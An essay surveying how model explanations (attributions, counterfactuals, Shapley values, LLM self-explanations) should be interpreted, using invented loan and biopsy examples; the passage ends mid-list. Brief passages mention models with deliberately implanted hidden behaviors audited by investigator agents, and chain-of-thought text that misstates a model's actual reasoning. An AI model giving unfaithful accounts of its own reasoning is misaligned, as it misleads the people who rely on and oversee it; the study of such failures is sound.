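# How people and automated systems should interpret and use explanations of machine learning models: the open questions

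## What a model explanation is and who reads it

A machine learning model is a rule, learned by a computer from examples, for turning inputs into outputs. A model explanation is an account, in any form, of why such a model gave a particular output or how it tends to behave. Lenders, doctors and judges consult models when making decisions about other people, and the people affected often want reasons. American and European law entitles them to some reasons for lending decisions. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that grew out of this demand, have published thousands of papers on methods but have done far less to settle what people should conclude from an explanation or how they should use it.

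Take an invented loan, small enough to check by hand. The lender's model looks at an applicant's yearly income, in units of 10,000, and at the number of payments the applicant has missed:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, so the lender refuses her.

### Four explanations of one refusal

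The lender could show her the rule. She could then check the arithmetic, work out what anyone else would score, and see that only income and missed payments counted.

A *feature attribution* is a list of scores for how much each input contributed to the output. To explain the refused applicant's score, we can compare her with the average applicant, who has an income of 4 and no missed payments and therefore scores 8. The refused applicant scores 5 points less. Her lower income contributes −2 and her missed payment −3. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate feature attributions for models too complicated for simple subtraction. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighborhood of a single input and uses the simple model's coefficients as the scores (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*). SHAP uses a formula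 from game theory for sharing out credit.

A *counterfactual explanation* names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, with 5,000 more income, the applicant would have scored 4 and got the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations after every automated decision, favorable or not, partly because a lender can do so without disclosing how its model works. There is usually more than one counterfactual explanation, and some describe changes the person can't make. A clean payment record would have raised this applicant's score to 6, but she cannot undo a missed payment. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that people change jobs or wait for a raise rather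 than adjusting features directly. This complicates even the advice to earn more. If the model also counted length of employment, a better-paid job would raise one input and lower the other, so she could earn the extra 5,000 and still miss the threshold.

Finally, the lender could ask a language model to write her a few sentences, such as "We could not approve your application because your record shows a missed payment and your income is modest for the amount requested. A longer history of on-time payments would strengthen a future application." This is the friendliest of the four explanations, but it is partly wrong because the rule doesn't use the amount requested or give points for on-time payments.

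Here the language model is describing a decision it did not make. When it explains its own answer, the explanation is called a *self-explanation*, and the step-by-step text it writes before answering is called its *chain of thought*. Either can mislead in the same way. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that such reasoning text can give valid steps to an answer without describing the computation that produced that answer.

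### What the numbers are relative to

If we instead compare the applicant with someone on the same income who has never missed a payment, the attribution becomes 0 for income and −3 for the missed payment, even though the model, the applicant and the refusal haven't changed. Some other comparisons raise the income figure above 0, so that her modest income counts in her favor.

| Compared with an applicant who has | That applicant's score | Income | Missed payment |
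|---|---|---|---|
| income 4, no missed payments (the average) | 8 | −2 | −3 |
| income 3, no missed payments | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| income 2, no missed payments (only just accepted) | 4 | +2 | −3 |
| income 0, no missed payments | 0 | +6 | −3 |

Every row is correct because the two contributions add up to the gap between the other applicant's score and her score of 3. A reader who sees "income: 0" therefore needs to know which comparison produced it. The zero does not mean that income was irrelevant to the refusal, since an extra 5,000 in income would have reversed the decision.

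There is usually no single natural comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that for data in tables, zero, the mean and the median are all defensible and can give quite different attributions. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary zero can be, using a linear model of height, weight and gender and a comparison person whose values are all zero. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if the data record men as 0, but it contributes −10 in an otherwise equivalent model where men are recorded as 1.

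American credit law leaves the same ambiguity open. A lender who refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, allows the lender to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. Suppose that people who only just pass this lender's test typically have an income of 2 and no missed payments. The refused applicant then gets two reasons if the lender compares her with all applicants, but one if it compares her with those who only just passed.

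With a linear rule and two inputs, the reference is the only thing left to choose. In more complicated models the effect of one input can depend on the others, and the *Shapley value*, the formula behind SHAP, handles this by averaging. For input *i* among *d* inputs it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest are "absent". In the loan, let an absent input take the average applicant's value. Then v is 8 with neither input present, 6 with income alone, 5 with the missed payment alone and 3 with both. Income's share is the average of 6 − 8 and 3 − 5, which is −2 again.

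But "absent" can mean other things. A method may replace the missing input with values from the whole population, or only with values from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already present. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that the different versions give very different results for the same model, and that some assign credit to inputs the model never uses. Suppose the lender's files also held each applicant's rent, which tends to rise with income. The rule would ignore rent, but an attribution could still assign part of the refusal to it.

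Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is the kind shown in the table, where the methods answer different questions and nobody has stated those questions. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the assumptions next to the scores.

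### Readable models, opaque models and their internals

The loan rule is an *interpretable model*. Anyone can read its coefficients, so the model serves as its own explanation. If the lender replaced it with a thousand decision trees or a neural network, a printout of the model would not help the applicant, but the lender could still give her an attribution, a counterfactual or a paragraph of text. These would be *post-hoc explanations*, produced afterwards for a model that was not built to be readable. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "interpretable" for models whose logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow. They prefer such models where feasible, but add that nobody yet knows how to build one for many modern systems, including large language models.

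Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the label "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, the part of a language-processing network that weighs some words more heavily than others. Researchers had taken those weights as a direct view of the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that.

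Other explanations describe what happens inside a network between input and output, where the model's state is a long list of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* splits these activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features have no names, so a person or another model usually labels each one by examining the inputs on which it is most active and noting what they have in common (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). For example, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature that responds to sports statistics in a network that sorts news articles by topic. A lender's network might have a feature that someone labels "trouble repaying". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey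 of 138 studies, treats any such label as a hypothesis to test on fresh inputs, including some on which the feature should be inactive. This caution seems warranted, since *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) still lists the reliability of automatic labels as an open concern. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a newer method that skips the labeling step and trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary English. The output is easier to read, but Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include made-up details about the text the model was processing.

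### The readers and their decisions

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They sorted the parties by role, because people in different roles want different things from the same system. The readers who matter most for model explanations are these:

- A developer has to decide whether the model is fit to use and what to fix. For the loan rule, that might mean asking whether one missed payment should really cost as much as 15,000 of income.
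- An expert who receives the model's advice, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has to decide whether to follow it in the case at hand.
- The person judged has to decide whether to accept the outcome, contest it, or change something and apply again.
- An auditor has to decide whether the system as a whole is lawful and safe, often from a record of past decisions.
- An automated system has to decide on its next step, possibly with no person reading along.

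One person can hold several of these roles. Someone planning a drive with a phone app both takes the advice and is affected by the result. A person's role also doesn't determine how much they know. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticizes earlier schemes for conflating role with knowledge, since an auditor may want the same fine detail about individual inputs as a developer without having the developer's training.

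The readers' interests can also conflict. The applicant would like to know exactly what to change, and the lender may worry that she will then game the score. European law now somewhat favours the applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be appropriate. The two-line loan rule might meet that standard as it stands, but for most real credit models an explanation closer to the counterfactual seems safer.

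Automated readers are the newest group, though Tomsett and colleagues already expected machines to take over some of these roles. One kind is an agent that analyzes data and must understand the models it fits. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a search for models that predict well and that a language model can answer numerical questions about from their printed description alone. Another kind is the *investigator agent*, an AI system that examines a second model with a set of tools and reports what it finds. *AuditBench* (2026) tests such agents on 56 models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviors, and finds that an agent can fail to make good use of relevant evidence even when a tool turns it up. A third kind is a training process that uses explanations as feedback to change the model. For instance, if attributions showed that a credit model relied on applicants' postcodes, the process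 could penalize that. Moshkovitz and colleagues count the lack of working pipelines for such feedback among the field's basic gaps.

### Faithful, convincing and useful

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what drove the model's behavior. It is *convincing*, or "plausible" in much of the literature, if readers find it believable. It is *useful* if it helps a reader make better decisions. People often confuse these properties, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse the first two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

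The loan example shows that an explanation can be faithful without being convincing or useful. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that, compared with someone on the same income with a clean record, her income contributed 0 and her missed payment contributed −3. This explanation is entirely faithful, but she may not believe it if she knows someone with a higher salary who got the loan despite a missed payment. She also can't act on it, because the missed payment is in the past.

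Suppose instead the lender gives as its reason that she has been in her job for only eight months. She finds this easy to believe because lenders do care about such things, but the rule has no input for length of employment. If she waits a year and applies again with the same income and record, she will score 3 again.

An explanation that is useful but not faithful is harder to picture. Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example that can be adapted to the loan officer. Suppose software highlights random words in the application when the model has judged correctly, and random punctuation marks when it has judged wrongly. The officer learns to recheck every file with highlighted punctuation, and makes fewer mistakes. Yet the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its score, and the officer need not believe that a comma ever mattered. The example is contrived, but milder versions are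 plausible. If explanations merely tend to look better when the model is right, people who read them will make better decisions, so better decisions are not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

The same split appears in work on network internals, where Lamsiyah and colleagues find that a feature can remain useful for steering a model even when the account of its role in the model's computation fails. Of the three properties, faithfulness is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe a complex model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness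 as necessary in most cases, but it may not be sufficient, because a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be informative.

Five views of how to read and use explanations differ over which of these properties should come first, and for whom. One is that an explanation's value depends on what it adds to a decision, and another is that it should let its reader predict what the model will do. The third is that explanations must fit the people who read them, the fourth is that their main readers will be machines, and the fifth is that important decisions should not rest on after-the-fact explanations at all. The open questions between these views are whether explanations improve people's decisions, whether they help automated agents, whether developers can use them to correct and train models, and whether an automated reader can stand in for a person.

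## The view that an explanation is worth what it adds to a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information for someone making a decision and value it by how much it can improve that person's decisions. On this view, a faithful explanation is worth nothing if it changes no decision, and even an unfaithful one could be worth a good deal if it improves decisions. Hullman acknowledged in an earlier blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), that one could defend even meaningless explanations if people made better decisions with them.

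Much of the case for this view comes from experiments that were hard to interpret. Hullman points out in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that researchers who test explanations on real tasks often find that the explanations help little, and then cannot tell why. The explanations may have been poor, or the task may have left nothing for even a good explanation to improve. To tell which, researchers need to know how well anyone could have done on the task, and they can calculate that only for a decision they have fully specified.

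### The decision and the ideal reader

Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test, for a patient who may have a disease. The possible *actions* are to order the biopsy or not. The *state*, which the doctor doesn't know when choosing, is whether the patient has the disease. The *utility* is a score for each combination of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't. Not ordering one scores something in between, such as 0.5, whether or not the patient is ill, because without a biopsy nobody finds out. The *signals* are what the doctor sees before choosing, such as a scan, a model's prediction and an explanation of that prediction.

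The following numbers are invented to complete the problem. Half of all scans look suspicious. The disease affects 70% of patients with suspicious scans and 10% of patients with other scans, so 40% of all patients have it.

The ideal reader knows all these frequencies, updates on the signal exactly as probability theory requires (hence "Bayesian"), and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. This reader's expected score with signal V is

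R_V = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

where u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s. For each value the signal can take, we find the action that does best on average among the patients with that value, and then we average over the values. Without any signal, the ideal reader has to treat every patient alike, and the score is

R_∅ = max_a E[ u(a, s) ]

In the example, a biopsy for everyone would average 0.4 and a biopsy for no one 0.5, so R_∅ is 0.5. With the scan, the ideal reader does a biopsy on the suspicious half, which averages 0.7, and not on the other half, which averages 0.5. The overall average is 0.6, the best anyone can do knowing only whether the scan looks suspicious. The scan is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

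A signal can be informative and still add nothing to a decision. Suppose that 45% of the patients with suspicious scans were ill, compared with 35% of the others. The scan would be evidence about the disease, but leaving the patient alone would be the better choice in both groups, so the ideal reader would score 0.5 with or without the scan.

### What an explanation adds for the ideal reader

Suppose a model makes a prediction from the scan, and an attribution method highlights the regions that most affected the prediction. We might expect the highlights to raise the ideal reader's score at least a little. Guo and colleagues prove that they don't. Their Proposition 1 is

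R_{X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z} = R_{X ∪ Ŷ}

where X is the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z an explanation computed only from those two. The proof is short. Once the scan and the prediction are fixed, the highlights can only come out one way, whether or not the patient is ill. Seeing them therefore leaves the probability of disease where it was, and the best action stays the same. By the same reasoning, the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal reader who has everything the model used.

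This argument rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other without learning anything more about the state, by leaving things out, lumping cases together or adding noise. A blurred photocopy of a scan is a garbling of the scan, and so is a one-word summary. Blackwell showed that a garbling is never worth more to an ideal reader than the original, whatever the actions and utilities. An explanation of this kind is a garbling of the input and the prediction.

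The ideal reader knows how often every possible scan goes with disease and so doesn't need the model either, which weakens this as a case against explanations. Guo and colleagues conclude only that anyone who offers such explanations is assuming that people fail to use all the information in front of them. That is surely a safe assumption about doctors, but it means that whether an explanation helps depends on how its reader falls short of the ideal.

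A doctor who finds scans hard to read may get the relevant information more easily from a highlight than from the whole image. A doctor who knows the odds but chooses erratically, perhaps from haste, can compare the highlighted regions with those she would have looked at herself and rely on the model when they agree. Someone who has no idea how scans relate to disease, or how often the model is right, has no basis for judging either the highlights or the prediction. An explanation could help that person only by giving direct information about whether the patient has the disease, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explanations.

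The proposition also has conditions that do not always hold. First, the reader must already have the input. A loan officer who had seen the refused applicant's score of 3 but not her file could learn from an attribution that the applicant had missed a payment, and even an ideal reader might use that information. Second, the explanation must depend only on the input and the prediction. This is reasonable when everyone knows which model is in use, but less so in an audit, where the unknown state may be a fact about the model. Two models can give the same answer to the same prompt while their internal activations differ, so even an ideal auditor could learn from an account of the activations which of the two she has. Proposition 1 therefore seems to apply more to advice about individual cases than to investigations of models.

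### Three values and the order of checking them

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that a researcher can estimate. One is the *theoretic value of explanation*, R_X − R_∅, which is the difference between the ideal reader's score with the input and without it. In the biopsy example it is 0.1. The explanation itself does not appear in this formula. If an explanation can only help people extract what the input already contains, the most it can add is the same for LIME, SHAP or a paragraph of text. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, treats this maximum as a property of the task, not of the method. When the maximum is low compared with the score from the prior alone, as with the scans that separate 45% from 35%, researchers should look for another task before they recruit participants.

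The *human-complementary value* is what the input would add for an ideal reader who already knew the doctor's decisions. If the doctor never orders a biopsy, her decisions give no information about who is ill, so the value is the full 0.1. The value is zero if she already orders one for every suspicious scan, because her decisions then give all the information that the scan would.

The *behavioral value* is the effect that the explanation actually has, which researchers measure by giving it to some doctors and not to others. The doctor who never orders a biopsy scores 0.5. With the explanation, she starts ordering biopsies for 80% of the suspicious scans. Her average on the suspicious half becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, and on the other half it stays at 0.5. Her overall score therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.58, which gives a behavioral value of 0.08.

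How much an explanation could add depends on where the doctor starts:

| The doctor's habit without the explanation | Score | Human-complementary value | Most that an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does a biopsy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Does a biopsy on everyone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Does a biopsy on 80% of suspicious scans and no others | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Does a biopsy on every suspicious scan and no others | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

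The doctor who biopsies everyone could gain more than the theoretic value, because she starts out making worse decisions than someone who ignores the scans and biopsies no one. The behavioral value can also be negative, if an explanation leads a doctor to abandon good decisions.

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and running the experiment only if both are large enough to matter. Those two values then help to interpret the experiment. Here, an improvement of 0.08 is four-fifths of what was possible. On a task with a theoretic value of 0.4, the same improvement would suggest that the doctors were still missing most of the useful information in the scans.

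An earlier version of their paper shows how much the second check can change the conclusion. The task is to estimate the price of a house from its year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material. These facts reduce an ideal reader's average percentage error by 24.2 points, but by only 9 points if the reader also has people's own price estimates, which already reflect much of the same information. A researcher who stopped at the first figure would expect far too much from any explanation.

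However, this check measures what people's decisions reveal, not how good the decisions are. A confused doctor who ordered a biopsy for every scan except the suspicious ones would get a very poor score of 0.3, but the human-complementary value would be 0, because an ideal reader could reverse her decisions. A low value therefore shows that people's decisions already contain the information, but not that people use it well.

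*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in the same way and points out that better benchmark scores only show that an AI's signal is worth more by itself. The value of an AI that advises people depends on the information the AI and the person have between them. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses complementary value as a training objective, fine-tuning a language model to explain useful signals in text that decision-makers had but did not use.

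### The chest X-ray demonstration

Guo and colleagues tried the method on a large set of hospital records and chest X-rays. The unknown state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from two blood tests with age-dependent cut-offs. They kept the biopsy utilities, with 0.5 for leaving the patient alone, and said they chose this figure only for demonstration. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the score from the prior alone. By their standard, explanations could help with this task.

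To calculate that number, the researchers grouped similar X-rays together. No two X-rays are identical, so without grouping, an ideal reader who knew the outcome for each image would appear to diagnose perfectly just by memorizing the answers. They chose the grouping so that the ideal reader did about as well on new cases as on the ones used to estimate the frequencies.

They then fine-tuned a model to predict the condition from the images and generated four kinds of explanation for its predictions. Two were LIME and SHAP attributions. The other two were the most similar X-ray for which the model made the same prediction and the most similar one for which it made a different prediction. For each kind, they calculated how well an ideal reader would do with the explanation alone.

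In the biopsy example, suppose the highlights fall on the heart in 80% of suspicious scans and 20% of the others. An ideal reader who saw only the highlights would order a biopsy whenever they fell on the heart, find disease in 58% of those biopsies, and score 0.54 overall. The highlights alone would be worth 0.04 out of the possible 0.1.

In the X-ray data, the example images contained more useful information than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations fell far short of 0.12. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from helping doctors get more information from the X-ray itself. Guo and colleagues caution that the ranking of the explanations may not match how well they work in practice.

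The demonstration is a weak test of the explanations because no doctor saw them. The "human decisions" in the data came from a rule that Guo and colleagues applied to radiologists' written reports. The ceiling of 0.12 applies to someone who knows only which group an X-ray belongs to. A radiologist could exceed it, because radiologists see the original image and may have examined the patient. Guo and colleagues recognize this problem and advise experimenters to show people the grouped version of the signals, but that would make the experiment less like a radiologist's job. They also apply the framework to data from earlier user studies and to a model audit with sparse autoencoder features.

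### The demand for actionable research

Some people who study the insides of neural networks make a similar demand. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field should judge its work by what it enables people to do. They call research actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability research.

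Orgad and colleagues rate such work on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers spell out the action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. *Validation* is how strong the evidence is that the action helps. One study they rate high on both extracted novel chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters. They rate early work that traced small circuits inside language models low on both, but still value it because others built on it.

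They name five domains in which it should be especially useful to know why a model behaves as it does:

- failures that persist as models get bigger, such as hallucinations
- alignment, where someone has to check that a model is pursuing the goals its developers intended
- targeted repairs that fix one behavior and leave the rest of the model alone
- the design of new architectures, which now proceeds largely by trial and error
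- the translation of a model's internal signals into concepts its users know, so that a radiologist hears about clinical signs rather than pixels

These are mostly prospects. Orgad and colleagues say that targeted repair is not yet fully practical. They also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who complained about a lack of actionability. They think part of the problem is that researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another, and they want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model.

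Hullman shares the aim but finds this guidance too loose. Researchers could choose a concrete task and report an improvement without showing how much improvement was possible. She adds that user studies often give participants no scoring rule, or a different one from the rule used to grade them. A doctor who considers a missed disease far worse than a needless biopsy might order a biopsy when the risk of disease is 30%. If the researcher grades her by the utilities above, she will look careless even if she read the scan perfectly.

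Hullman is right about experiments in which the researcher chooses the task. But when the task is designing a new architecture, it is hard to see how anyone could write down the states and utilities before knowing the results of the research. The looser standard of Orgad and colleagues can at least be applied there, and scoring can wait until there is a definite decision to score.

### When people disagree about the utility

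The biopsy calculation assumes a value of 0.5 for leaving a patient alone, but a surgeon, a patient and an insurer might each choose a different number. Many uses of explanations have no agreed utility. Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, replies that people who refuse to state a utility usually judge decisions anyway, without saying by what standard. She advises trying several plausible utilities to see how the conclusions change. If there is no way to define a right answer, she thinks researchers should not evaluate the decisions.

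In the biopsy example, leaving the patient alone has a score of ε, and the best policy is to do a biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds ε. A dispute about utilities therefore becomes a dispute about where to set a threshold. The scan is worth 0.15 if ε is 0.4, and 0.05 if ε is 0.2 or 0.6. It is worth nothing if ε is below 0.1 or above 0.7, because the doctor would make the same choice for every patient. If a hospital's staff can agree only that ε lies between 0.2 and 0.6, they still know that the scan is worth at least 0.05.

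Guo and colleagues generalize this using a result that any utility function for a yes-or-no state breaks down into threshold problems of this kind. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as informative for every possible decision, so nobody needs to choose a utility function. But this condition is demanding, since each of two explanations may do better at some thresholds. The worst case can also be uninformative. The guaranteed value of our scan over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is zero, so someone still has to rule out the extreme thresholds.

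A reader's attitude to risk can matter as much as the stakes. *Explaining models*, a paper in economic theory, considers a decision-maker who cannot understand the true model and gets a simpler one instead, similar to what LIME provides. A simple model fitted by least squares is as good as understanding the true one if the decision-maker wants the best average payoff, but no explanation helps if they want the best worst-case payoff.

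Guo and colleagues concede that their method does not cover some decisions. For example, an investor choosing a start-up that might transform an industry cannot learn much from past investments. They leave the question of what explanations are for in such cases to future work.

### Respect for the person and understanding for its own sake

A different objection, from a commenter on Hullman's post, is that subjecting someone to an opaque algorithm imposes values on them, and that an explanation might make up for some of that even if it leads to worse decisions by the official measure. The commenter imagined an AI counselor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enroll out of indignation. Her expected regret would go up, but she would have acted on values that the counselor's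 measure left out. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated decision problem is wrong. But she doubted that this explained the vagueness of some research on explanations, since researchers seemed to struggle to state their goals even on tasks that suited optimization.

Experimental evidence suggests that explanations can bring values other than profit into a decision. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted the risk of default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximizing advice when explanations revealed that it penalized non-White or female borrowers. Those explanations made decisions worse as measured by profit, but may have made them better under a utility that also counts fairness. The framework can accommodate either utility but does not determine which is right, and an evaluator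 who counts only profit will treat the overrides as errors.

Chan also found that when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, which looks like willful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed in purely financial terms or left out demographics. In a second experiment, people undervalued even explanations that complemented their knowledge and made their decisions more accurate. How much people want an explanation therefore seems a poor guide to its value for either profit or fairness.

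None of this settles what a lender owes the refused loan applicant. The lender could tell her its reasons out of respect, even if she would accept the refusal and never apply again. One could add respect to the utility function as another quantity to trade off, but many people who believe in a right to reasons would object that a right is supposed to hold even when honoring it improves nothing. Guo and colleagues do not answer that objection, and their framework may not be suited to answering it.

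Some researchers also want to understand models for the sake of understanding, or because they cannot yet tell which findings will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't object to curiosity-driven work and want actionability to be a yardstick rather than a requirement for every paper. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that a yardstick tends to become a requirement. Once people recognize only progress on a task metric, nobody asks separately whether they have learned anything about the model, and only research that beat a simpler method survives. This risk seems real because, by Orgad and colleagues' own account, publication incentives already shape what people in the field study.

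Hullman answers that decision theory can evaluate beliefs as well as actions. A researcher can ask the doctor for the probability that the patient is ill and score her answer with a rule under which she does best by reporting what she really believes. This lets the researcher distinguish two failures that could look the same from her choices alone. If her probabilities are good but her choices are poor, she understood the explanation and failed to apply it, whereas if her probabilities are poor, she never got the information.

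But the scoring rule that matches the biopsy decision depends only on whether the doctor's probability is above or below 0.5. A doctor who says 51% and one who says 99% would both order the biopsy, so they get the same score. Squared error would give them different scores, but it in effect averages over many possible decisions instead of using the one the evaluator specified. Both rules also score beliefs about the patient. To test whether the doctor understands the model, the researcher would have to make the model's behavior the unknown state and ask her, for instance, what it would predict if the scan were slightly different.

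## The view that an explanation should let its reader predict the model

Some researchers think the purpose of an explanation is to let its reader predict what the model will do. They think it should give a true account of what drives the model, and that we can check whether it does by asking the reader what the model will do next. For example, a doctor who can say what a model would predict for a slightly different scan has learned something about the model, even if none of her decisions change.

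False explanations can do harm. A loan applicant who is wrongly told that she was rejected because she is new in her job may wait a year, apply again and be rejected again. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how a doctor may follow a diagnosis that rests on the wrong evidence, and how a developer may try to fix an input that had nothing to do with an error.

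A false explanation can still help for a while. The loan officer who rechecked every file with highlighted punctuation made fewer mistakes because the highlights happened to coincide with the model's errors. That could end when the lender updates the software or different kinds of people start to apply. The officer would get no warning, since she knows nothing true about how the model works. The decision framework of Guo and colleagues would reveal the loss only if someone measured her decisions again. With a faithful explanation, she could work out what to expect from the model for a new applicant.

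### Why faithfulness is hard to test

A complex model's real reasons are unknown. Schuster and Boge (2025) call this the ground-truth problem in *How can we trust opaque systems?* Researchers use indirect tests instead, but these tests measure different things.

Randomization tests scramble the model's learned weights and check that the explanation changes. They expose methods that merely trace outlines in the input, but an explanation can change and still be wrong. Perturbation tests delete or alter the inputs the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's response is a poor guide to its usual behavior. Retraining tests remove the important inputs from the training data, train a new model and measure how far its accuracy drops. They show whether a new model needs those inputs,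 which is not quite the same as whether the old one used them.

Even two perturbation tests can disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points of risk if an applicant has a missed payment, heavy debts or both, and 3 more if she has just changed jobs. An applicant with all three has a risk of 7. One explanation attributes her risk to the missed payment and another to the new job. A test that removes the cited factor favors the second explanation, because removing the missed payment leaves the risk at 7, while removing the new job lowers it to 4. A test that starts with none of the three factors and adds only the cited one favors the first, because the missed payment adds 4 points and the new job adds 3.

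| Explanation | Risk if only this factor remains | Risk if only this factor goes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 4 | 7 |
| New job | 3 | 4 |

A *sufficiency* test keeps only the factor named in the explanation and measures how much of the risk remains, so the missed payment scores higher. A *comprehensiveness* test removes that factor and measures how far the risk falls. The new job scores higher on this test, because the debts keep the 4 points in place when the missed payment is removed.

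Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and another common one can all reverse each other's rankings. They rewrite eight tests in a single formula to see where they differ, and conclude that the tests mostly check different claims rather than measure one quantity imperfectly. For example, the missed payment alone produces most of the risk, but the risk also depends on the new job. A list of factors could mean either claim, so someone has to decide which it means based on how people will use the list.

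Shanklin and colleagues try this on the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse, which have to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The formula assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, nothing in the notice would lead her to check it. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, because removing one factor at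 a time also fails in some cases. In the example above of the missed payment and the debts, that method would count neither as contributing.

Such conflicts are common in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, finds two faithfulness metrics that do not correlate with any of the others. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two pass-or-fail tests of written explanations disagreed on 48% of the cases in one dataset, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

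### The disagreement problem

Without an agreed test, people have had to choose between conflicting explanations by other means. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. They then measured the disagreement between six methods. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the level of detail. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large regions of an image with a correlation of 0.90, but two other methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

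In a further study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for a network that predicted a defendant's risk score. When the two conflicted, participants gave three main kinds of reason for their choice:

- one method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%)
- one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%)
- LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%)

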